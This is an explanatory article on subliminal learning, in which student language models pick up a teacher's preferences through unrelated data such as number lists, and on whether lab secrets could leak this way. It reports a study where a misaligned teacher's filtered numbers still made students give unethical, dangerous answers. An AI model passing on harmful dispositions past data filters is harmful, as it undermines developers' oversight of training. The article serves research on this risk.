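# Hidden trait transmission between AI models through unrelated outputs, and whether secrets could travel the same way

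## Teacher models, student models and secrets held in weights

In subliminal learning, an AI model (the student) picks up a trait from another model (the teacher) by training on data that the teacher produced and that have no visible connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises their finding that a student can pick up a trait even from number sequences, provided that it shares a base model with the teacher. The effect is relevant to ordinary practice because developers routinely train models on other models' outputs. If a liking for owls can pass through a list of numbers, confidential information such as an unpublished training method might pass the same way.

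### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step to raise the probability of the text that actually came next. The larger of the two models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens of text.

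That first long stage is pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing network, usually on a much smaller and narrower set of examples.

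"Base model" often means a network right after pretraining. In work on subliminal learning, the term has to cover any network from which both teacher and student are made, even one that its developer has already trained to follow instructions.

Suppose the text so far is "My favourite animal is the". A model might give these probabilities (the figures are invented, and the rest of the vocabulary is left out):

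| Next token | No instruction | After the instruction "You love owls" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 50% | 12% |
| cat | 30% | 8% |
| dolphin | 15% | 5% |
| owl | 5% | 75% |

A program writes text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. A reader who sees "dog" learns that "dog" was possible, but almost nothing about whether "owl" had a 5% or 6% chance.

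The instruction in the right-hand column is a system prompt, text that a developer places ahead of the user's conversation. DeepSeek's most thorough reasoning mode uses one that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." A system prompt changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes afresh for each piece of text, but not its weights. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 61 layers, and each works on a vector of 7,168 numbers for every token. Researchers can also change behaviour by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, directly to these activations.

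Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use the method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 × r, A is r × 4,096, and r is the rank. At rank 8, that leaves 65,536 numbers to train, compared with nearly 17 million in W, and the addition can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

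### Distillation on soft labels and on sampled tokens

Distillation means training one model to imitate another model's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Large models take a lot of computation to run, and they wanted a small model that could do most of the same work. Their main idea was that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. For example, an image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. The full list of probabilities, which they called soft targets and later writers often call soft labels, keeps this information, which is lost if the picture is simply labeled "BMW".

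Very small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them. A network first computes a raw score z for each option, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. At T = 2, the left-hand column of the table becomes roughly 38% dog, 29% cat, 21% dolphin and 12% owl, so training a student to match these figures puts much more emphasis on getting "owl" right.

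They tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. Then they removed every picture of a 3 from the data on which the student trained. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had raised a single number in the network that set its overall readiness to answer "3". (Before that correction it missed 133 of the 1,010 threes; afterwards it missed 14.)

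This is an early warning about filtering by subject, since deleting all the 3s did not delete what the teacher's outputs conveyed about 3s. It falls well short of subliminal learning, though, because every soft label contained an explicit probability for "3". Anyone who read the label for a picture of a 2 could see the probability the teacher had assigned to its being a 3.

For language models the same procedure runs token by token. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses the standard measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the L positions of a text:

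loss = (1/L) Σ_k KL(p_teacher,k ‖ p_student,k)

At each position, the divergence is the sum of p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student) over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training on soft labels in this way is also called logit distillation.

The other form uses only tokens sampled from the teacher. The student trains on this text, and its loss at each position is −log p_student(the teacher's token). For instance, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 4,000 answers sampled from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. An automated judge then preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 79% of comparisons, excluding ties. A developer who can reach the teacher only through a commercial interface often has to work this way, because the interface returns text with few or none of the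 probabilities.

Both forms train the student toward the teacher's probabilities, because the sampled-token loss, averaged over many samples, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus a constant that the student cannot affect. Sampled tokens are a noisier signal, however. In the animal example, estimating a 5% probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 draws, whereas a soft label gives the probability directly. Sampled text therefore carries faint traces of the teacher's probabilities, which no reader could see in any single line but which become clearer as the amount of text grows.

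Large developers now routinely use distillation to build models. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models in separate domains, then replaced a whole stage of reinforcement learning with distillation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design with two teachers, one trained for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The student writes its own text, and the teacher that suits the task supplies its probabilities at every position. The student therefore learns skills and conduct in the same way, from its teachers' probabilities.

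Developers filter such data because students learn their teachers' mistakes along with their strengths. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes merging specialist models that share a base model. A few answers repeated themselves endlessly and made up a large share of the tokens. Once those answers were removed, the merged model matched its mathematics specialist. Filters of this kind detect problems in the text itself, such as loops, errors or forbidden topics. If a trait could reach a student only through text about that trait, a good enough filter would always stop it.

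### Dispositions, skills and memorised facts

What a model might pass on falls into kinds that behave differently, and evidence about one kind does not carry over to the others.

A disposition, such as a preference for owls, is a tendency that affects many different outputs. A single sentence can create one. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teacher gets a system prompt such as "You love cats." The student answers 50 open questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", and its preference is measured as the share of answers that express the trait. A modest shift in probabilities is enough to make a disposition visible.

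Skills, such as counting the letters in a word, depend on regularities. A student can often learn a skill from new examples, without seeing the ones the teacher learned from, because the same rule applies to both sets. A student that has learned to count letters should succeed on words that were not in its training data, so the skill can be tested with such words.

A memorised fact is specific information that no general pattern implies. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model with a peak learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights) of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, and the smaller one with 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. An experienced engineer could guess the rough size of these numbers, but nobody could work out that the second is exactly 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. A model can reliably produce that figure only if it appeared in the training data or in the text the model is continuing, or if something else has fixed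 it in the weights.

The same two models show that a smaller model can nearly match a larger one at a skill while recalling far fewer facts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the smaller base model scores 90.8 and the larger 92.6. On a verified version of SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the scores are 30.1 and 55.2. DeepSeek trained both on a similar quantity of text, so the simplest reading is that the larger network has more room for isolated facts, while the smaller one has enough for the arithmetic. However, the larger model leads by 64.5 to 57.4 on MATH, a harder set of problems, and GSM8K may be too easy to separate them.

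Real research secrets combine ideas, facts, skills and dispositions. DeepSeek's report describes two remedies for sudden failures in training. Its models send each token to a few of many internal sub-networks, and DeepSeek found that training became steadier when a slightly older copy of the weights made that choice. The second remedy was to clamp certain internal values to the range from −10 to 10. The company admits that it lacks a full theory of why either works. It published both, but they would have been typical trade secrets if it had kept them private. The idea of clamping can be stated in a sentence, and the ±10 range is a fact that can be memorised. Getting clamping to run inside a large training system takes skill. A model trained on the team's code might also acquire a disposition to try clamping whenever training goes wrong, and a student model could inherit that disposition without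 being able to state the method.

### Why laboratories keep training methods secret

Methods of this kind account for much of the recent progress in AI. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, Kaplan believes algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number. But computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

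According to the article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gain therefore came after pretraining, though the figures do not show how much was due to better methods and how much to heavier use of reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that is right, a laboratory whose methods are a year behind needs about six times as much compute to build an equally capable model, and one two years behind needs about 36 times as much. The estimate is rough because it inherits the weaknesses of benchmarks and treats capability as a single number, but even a factor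 of two or three would save a great deal of money on the largest training runs.

AI laboratories are wary of releasing information that could help competitors. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated before publishing the company's pretraining losses, which are only summary figures, because doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

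Until recently, people kept such secrets in their heads and in internal documents. AI systems are now doing more of the algorithmic research, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to speed up progress further. A laboratory therefore has a reason to train a model on one team's confidential methods. That model then writes code for other teams, generates practice problems and answers questions, and some of this material may go into the training data of a model with far more users.

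Part of the risk is ordinary leakage. If the code contains the clamp at ±10, the next model can learn it from the code, and a careful filter can look for it. A secret would be harder to catch if it passed through the lines left after filtering, which are all about something else. A teacher and student in one laboratory may well share a base model, the condition under which Cloud and colleagues saw preferences pass through numbers. A direct test would need a control student, trained in the same way on the outputs of a teacher that never saw the secret. If the first student gave the unpublished learning rate more often than the control did, the secret would have passed through the outputs.

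## The number-sequence experiment and how well it replicates

Cloud and colleagues released their paper in July 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. Other groups have since tried its number-sequence experiment on at least half a dozen open models, often with the original code. Most found the effect in at least some cases, but they disagree about how much it depends on the details of training.

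### From an owl prompt to an owl-loving student

The teacher is usually an ordinary chat model with a system prompt. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, quote one that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The rest of the prompt names owls as the model's favourite animal and asks it to fill its answers with that love. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* describes a teacher that was instead fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers expressing a liking for cats. Its students named cats in only 19.2% of their answers, far less often than a prompted teacher's students did.

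The teacher then continues lists of numbers. A program builds each request by combining stock phrases at random, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible requests at about 640,000. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the request gives the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more, of at most three digits each, separated by commas and with no other text. The owl teacher's reply begins 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. Smaller models can simply reuse the numbers they are given. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the request contains 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483, and an owl-prompted Gemma 2B, a small Google model, replied with the same five numbers twice in shuffled order.

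A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. van der Weijden and colleagues had each teacher write 30,000 replies, filtered them and kept 10,000, so that every student trained on the same amount of data. Some groups add a language model as a second filter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* used one to look for hidden references to cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer code for letters.

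The student starts as an unmodified copy of the model used for the teacher. It trains on the requests and the surviving replies, as sampled tokens, and never sees the owl prompt. Researchers then count how many of its answers to the 50 favourite-animal questions name an owl.

A control student goes through the same training on number lists from a model with no favourite animal, because training on numbers can shift a model's preferences by itself. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using one system prompt for training and another for questioning. The students named wolves less than 1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The teacher's preference for wolves can't explain this drop, so something else about the training must have caused it.

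Cloud and colleagues got their main results using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students.

### Code, reasoning and a misaligned teacher

In the original paper's experiments, traits also passed through snippets of computer code and step-by-step reasoning about maths problems, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. Preferences passed through code less reliably than through numbers. For instance, a GPT-4.1 nano student picked up a liking for sequoias from numbers but not from code.

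Later groups have tested other kinds of data. van der Weijden and colleagues had teachers continue chess openings, and the students still picked up preferences, though more weakly than from numbers. The chess data was noisy because they had only checked that the moves were in proper notation, and most of the continuations were probably not legal games. They also expected lists of one-digit numbers to transmit less of the trait than lists of three-digit numbers, because the teacher has fewer options at each step, but transfer grew stronger as the numbers got shorter. They tentatively suggest that a small set of possible tokens concentrates the signal.

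In the most worrying version of the experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful or malicious answers, write number sequences. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students trained on the remaining numbers were still more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. This is much more serious than passing on a favourite animal, because the numbers carried a general tendency to behave badly despite a filter aimed at that tendency.

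Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the magazine that the filters might have missed some meaningful references. The researchers accept that this is possible but think the effect occurs without such references. Cloud's evidence is that a model that only reads the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait, even if it generated them. But training on the same lists can give the model a new preference.

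Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both sets of lists had the same odd peaks at numbers such as 123 and 678. If the trait had depended on a few panda-related numbers, the classifier would probably have found them, but it could have missed a subtler pattern.

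However, numbers in a prompt can sometimes change a model's preferences. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* found that prompting a model with just "087" can make it favour owls. The researchers identified this number by setting up a model to write "owl" and checking which numbers became more probable at the same time, rather than taking it from a teacher's lists. Ordinary carrier data, by contrast, seems to change a model's preferences only through training.

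### Which models show the effect

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments exactly, because the company no longer offers fine-tuning for those models and never published how its service trained them. Other researchers can still use open models, but Cloud and colleagues got much less consistent results with those.

The most studied of these models is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences for only four animals transferred in it: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 67.7% of answers, against 2.0% for the untrained model. The effect is large but varies widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 86% over six runs.

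van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the general finding in Qwen and extended it to people. After training on numbers from a teacher that admired Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, and the control student in about 0.06%. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. But some animals went the wrong way. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs and tigers named those animals less often than control students did.

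After training, only about half of the trait students' answers to the animal questions were valid, compared with about 99% of the control students' answers. Most of the rest were neither proper answers nor refusals. A student can therefore score high for an animal even if it no longer answers normally, which is one reason for later groups to check whether their students still write sensible prose.

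Gemma 3 4B shows the effect more weakly than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none for any preference or carrier that van der Weijden and colleagues tried. They suggest that the vulnerability may be avoidable and that it is worth finding out what makes Ministral different. It may be too early to ask that, because they fine-tuned their student models at only one rank and one learning rate, and other work on Qwen shows that changing either can make the effect appear or vanish.

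Nief and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with cats, eagles and wolves and saw almost no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* covers 16 animals and reports transfer for some of them in both Llama and OLMo 3 7B. In the same paper, a Llama teacher also passed on a liking for tigers by paraphrasing ordinary instructions. The weak results with three animals therefore don't show that Llama can't pick up traits this way.

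The effect also occurs in small models and in models that handle images. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for trees and colours passed between copies of Pythia-160M, which is less than one-fortieth the size of the Qwen model, whether training used sampled tokens or soft labels. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the largest effect for pandas in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, when the teacher always wrote its most probable token. The gap between these students and the controls widened with more training examples.

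Transfer is inconsistent in nearly all of this work. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether paraphrased sentences could carry traits between a teacher and student that were both GPT-4.1 nano. Two of five traits passed strongly, two weakly and one not at all. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), the teacher's only output was its judgement of other text, and the researchers struggled to get consistent results across animals with Qwen2.5-7B. Results for a handful of animals are therefore a poor guide to whether other information would pass.

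### The dispute over LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the whole effect is an artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. They ran about 10,000 experiments, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 number lists per student, and varied the rank from 1 to 512. Transfer rose with rank and then fell. By their measure, the untrained model named cats in 9.5% of answers, while students did so in 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. Transfer peaked at higher ranks for eagles and owls. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

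Feng and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, found that two other settings had produced much of this pattern. Without that finding, the pattern would suggest that subliminal learning is of little concern to a large laboratory that trains all of a model's weights.

One was the learning rate, which Nief and colleagues had kept at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every rank. A rank-256 addition is the sum of 256 separate parts, while a rank-1 addition has only one, so steps of the same size change the model much less at rank 1. Feng and colleagues also got the inverted U when they used the same rate for every rank. But when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, and a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3%.

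The amount of data accounted for the rest. The researchers generated larger sets, up to a million lists, and made only one training pass over each of the largest. With 500,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, students at every rank they tried acquired a strong preference for cats, as did fully fine-tuned students. With an owl-loving teacher, students at ranks from 2 to 256 named owls in 92% to 100% of answers after 250,000 lists, and a fully fine-tuned student reached 86% after a million. A preference for dogs was harder to transmit, and full fine-tuning required the full million lists.

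Repeating the same data did not make up for having less of it. The team trained students on one set of 10,000 lists for up to 40 passes. The students memorised the lists within a few passes, and their preference for cats kept rising slowly. But those with high ranks never reached the level that two passes over 25,800 different lists produced.

Feng and colleagues explain this as a competition between two ways of fitting the data. A student can memorise the individual lists, or it can make one simple change that reproduces the teacher's general tendencies, which also transfers the trait. Memorising takes more capacity with each added list, while the simple change takes the same amount however many there are. More lists also contain more divergence tokens, the positions at which teachers with different traits would write different numbers. A low-rank student has little capacity for memorising,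 so the simple change becomes the easier way to fit the data with fewer lists.

They tested this by restraining the high-rank students in another way, shrinking the trained weights slightly toward zero after each training step. This is a standard way to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student never named cats without the shrinking, but named them 78% of the time with it. A rank-256 student trained with the shrinking reached 79%. So the effect doesn't depend on LoRA itself, and some ordinary ways of limiting how far a model changes make it stronger.

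How the teacher gets its trait also matters. George Morgulis and John Hewitt gave the teacher its trait with a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. When Feng and colleagues repeated that experiment, full fine-tuning passed on the trait from just 10,000 lists.

The claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact is therefore wrong as a general statement, but part of the evidence behind it holds up. With 10,000 to 26,000 lists from a prompted teacher, several groups agree that full fine-tuning passes on little or nothing. The decline at high ranks is real at that scale as well. Only the failure at low ranks seems to have come from the choice of learning rate. (The claim that transfer depends on a particular type of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, has had a similar fate, since plain gradient descent also works with enough different lists.)

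For each rank, Feng and colleagues report results from the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer, provided the student still wrote coherent text. A developer who knew nothing about the trait would pick the rate at which the student best predicted new data. When the researchers chose the rate that way, cats and dolphins still transferred well at low ranks, but owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. Their main figures therefore show what can happen under favourable settings and are probably too high for an ordinary training run.

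Tuning also made some traits transfer that had not done so in earlier experiments. Cloud and colleagues had found that a liking for kangaroos or leopards did not pass between Qwen models. At rank 1, with a well-chosen learning rate, Feng and colleagues got strong transfer for kangaroos, and for frogs and rabbits, two animals for which transfer had failed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The method worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and the liking for leopards still didn't transfer reliably.

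The amount of data is probably the most important of these findings for the question of secrets. Half a million short lists contain only a few tens of millions of tokens, which a laboratory could easily collect from an internal research model. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. However, each of these experiments used a teacher with one strong trait in every request, and real training data would mix the teacher's output with much other text.

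### Dependence on the system prompt

Nief and colleagues also found that a trait may appear only in a setting that resembles the training data. Qwen2.5's default system prompt is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In the standard experiment, the student sees this prompt both during training and when answering questions. The researchers changed the prompt at one or both stages. The table gives the share of answers that named a wolf after training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers. The untrained model's share was 8.9%.

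| Prompt in training | Prompt in questioning | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| empty | empty | 13.1% | 19.9% | 16.0% | 11.4% |

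At rank 32, removing the Qwen prompt cut the preference from 50.4% to 12.9%. The highest figure overall, 97.9%, came from telling the Qwen model at both stages that it was ChatGPT, created by OpenAI.

Even the 12.9% may overstate the transfer. Among students trained under the Qwen prompt and questioned with an empty one, the share naming wolves hardly changes with rank. When students are questioned under the ChatGPT prompt, the share is always between 15% and 20%, whether they trained with the Qwen prompt or with none. The simplest explanation is that untrained Qwen already names wolves more often under these prompts than the single baseline of 8.9%. If so, little or nothing transferred.

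Using the same prompt at both stages isn't always enough either. With the ChatGPT prompt in both training and questioning, the cat and owl shares never exceeded 1.5%. The presence of the text seems to matter more than its exact position. When the researchers trained owl students with the Qwen text in the system prompt and then moved it to the start of the user's message for questioning, the owl share at rank 128 rose from 13.5% to 57.9%.

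They also tested which tokens the trait depends on. LoRA keeps the trained weights separate from the original ones, so they could switch them on for some tokens and off for others. Switching them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, and switching them on everywhere except that word removed nearly all of it. When the system prompt was empty, the trait depended on the markers that the chat format puts around every message. Without those markers, the effect disappeared. The trait seems to become tied to whatever text appears in every training example.

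Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. That is reasonable from the view of someone trying to send a trait reliably, but less reassuring for a developer trying to rule one out. A student could show no sign of the trait under the system prompt used in testing, then show it when a user happens to supply the right one. Feng and colleagues always kept Qwen's default prompt, so their results don't contradict this dependence on the prompt or show whether training on half a million lists would remove it.

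### Why sampled answers can miss a trait

Nearly all of these figures come from counting words in sampled answers, and this method may account for some of the failures. Nief and colleagues noticed that students whose teachers favoured wolves often named the wolverine, and that students whose teachers favoured dragonflies often favoured bees. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures such side effects and finds that a related trait can increase more than the one the teacher had. Questions that ask for one word can also miss a trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the right animal when asked for a short story.

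A preference can grow for a long time before it appears in any sampled answer, because programs that run chat models often exclude the less probable tokens. By default, Qwen2.5 samples only from the most probable tokens, stopping when their probabilities add up to 80% or there are 20 of them, whichever comes first.

In the earlier invented example, an unprompted model gave dog 50%, cat 30%, dolphin 15% and owl 5%. Dog and cat add up to 80%, which fills the quota, so the program never writes "owl". If training raises owl to 12% and shrinks the others in proportion, dog, cat and dolphin fill the quota, and still none of the sampled answers name an owl. At 15%, owl overtakes dolphin and enters the set, and its share of the answers jumps from zero to about 17%.

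To avoid this, Feng and colleagues also gave the student the start of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measured the probability that the next token would be the target animal, averaged over eight such openings. In one full fine-tuning run on 500,000 lists, the share of sampled answers naming a cat stayed near zero for about a thousand training steps and then rose sharply, but the probability of "cat" had been rising smoothly since the start. If the run had been stopped early, the sampled answers alone would have made it look as if full fine-tuning transmitted nothing.

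This may partly explain why high ranks looked so poor. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* covers 12 students built on a newer Qwen model, each trained on 100,000 number lists. At rank 8, the log-probability of the teacher's favourite rose by 3.87 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 48. At rank 256 it rose by 3.42, a factor of about 31, and it rose in all 12 students at both ranks. Nief and colleagues had seen sampled preferences fade at rank 256, but they used a different model and a tenth of the data, so the method of measurement is unlikely to be the only cause of the difference.

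Rare facts would be especially easy to miss in sampled answers. Before any transfer, a student model would assign a tiny probability to an exact unpublished learning rate, and even if that probability rose a hundredfold, the figure might never appear in a sample. A test for leaked secrets should therefore compare probabilities as well as sampled answers, using the same system prompt as in the student's training.

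## Why teacher and student must start from the same weights

In most experiments so far, the student began as a copy of the teacher's base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to think this matters. If two networks start from the same weights, a small step toward imitating the teacher on any inputs cannot, to a first approximation, move the student away from the teacher. But the proof covers much less than real training involves, and recent experiments have found some transfer between models that started from different weights. A shared base model still makes a large difference to transfer, but it is not strictly necessary.

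### The first step of imitation

Put the base model's weights in one long list, w. Fine-tuning adds a small change D, so the teacher's weights are w + D. Let f be the list of outputs on the carrier inputs (the requests for more numbers, say), and let J be the table of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. Each entry of J is the rate at which one output changes as one weight changes. For a small D,

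f(w + D) ≈ f(w) + JD

JD is therefore the trace that the teacher's fine-tuning leaves in its carrier outputs. The student starts at w and trains to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At w, the gradient of that error is −JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Training steps go against the gradient, so with a learning rate η the student's first step is

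s = η JᵀJD

To check whether this step goes toward the teacher, take its inner product with D, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

D · s = η DᵀJᵀJD = η ‖JD‖²

A squared length is never negative. If JD is zero, the fine-tuning leaves no trace in the carrier outputs and the student's weights don't change. Otherwise, a small enough step brings them closer to the teacher's. The calculation doesn't depend on what the carrier inputs are about.

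A student can move closer to the teacher in weights without acquiring its trait, so the theorem also assumes that the teacher got the trait from a single training step on some loss L, such as the error on questions about owls. Then D is −ε∇L, where ε is the teacher's learning rate, and the student's step s changes L by about ∇L · s = −(η/ε)‖JD‖². This change is zero or negative, so the student gets no worse at the trait and usually gets a little better.

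This does not hold for a student that starts from different weights. The gap between its outputs and the teacher's comes mostly from differences between the two base models and only partly from the trait. The student also has its own table of derivatives, J′, so its step is J′ᵀ times that gap, and the inner product of that step with D can be positive or negative. Even in two networks of the same design, the five-thousandth weight of one generally has no relation to the five-thousandth weight of the other. If the designs differ, the networks may not even have the same number of weights.

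Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, stress that the theorem is local. It covers only the student's first step from the shared starting point, since later steps start from other weights, where the derivatives differ. The teacher's change also has to be small. They tested this by training teachers at increasingly high learning rates. The students improved at first, because a stronger teacher leaves a clearer trace, then got worse once the teachers had moved too far for the straight-line approximation to hold.

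The usual owl experiment breaks two further assumptions. First, a system prompt does not change the weights, so D is zero for a prompted teacher. The argument then applies only if some small change to the weights would have roughly the same effect as the prompt. Second, the student trains on sampled tokens rather than the teacher's full probabilities. Averaged over many draws, its first step still has a non-negative inner product with D, but a particular set of draws can push it either way, and a filter that drops some replies changes the average. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise treats transfer as expected when the student trains on full probabilities, but as needing further explanation when it trains on sampled tokens.

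### An example with two weights

For example, a network might have two weights, (a, b), and answer an input (x, y) with ax + by. The base model has weights (0, 0), and fine-tuning turns it into a teacher with weights (1, 1). The only carrier input is (1, 0), for which the teacher outputs 1.

The student starts at (0, 0) and trains until it also gives 1 on the carrier input. Its second weight has no effect on that output, so training never changes it, and the student ends at (1, 0). It has moved closer to the teacher, from a distance of about 1.41 to a distance of 1. Here is how it does on questions that were not in its training:

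| Input | Base model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the carrier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), a private question | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The student has learned half of the teacher's answer to the private question without ever seeing the question. It has learned nothing about the teacher's answer on (0, 1). On (1, −1), it agreed with the teacher before training and disagrees afterwards, even though its weights are now closer to the teacher's. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student.

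Now suppose a second network represents the private question as (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). (Real networks build such representations in their earlier layers, and two networks trained separately will generally build different ones.) If the second network trains on the same carrier outputs, it also ends at (1, 0), but its answer to the private question is still 0. The carrier outputs contain the same information for both students, but only the first student's weights are arranged so that learning the carrier also changes its answer.

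Zhang and Chen derive the general version. To first order, a student that matches the carrier outputs with the smallest possible change to its weights recovers only the part of D that lies in directions affecting those outputs. In the example, the part of (1, 1) it recovers is (1, 0).

Zhang and Chen then tested how much of a hidden behaviour is visible through an ordinary task. They trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then made the teacher by training it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the network as it was before the swap and learned only to match the teacher's digit scores on pictures of digits. With a very narrow network of four hidden units, the student confused trousers and sandals in the same way about 41% as often as its teacher (standard error 16 points). Wider networks of the same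 type passed on less, and two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, passed on almost nothing. They also simulated a quantum network, which passed on about 95%.

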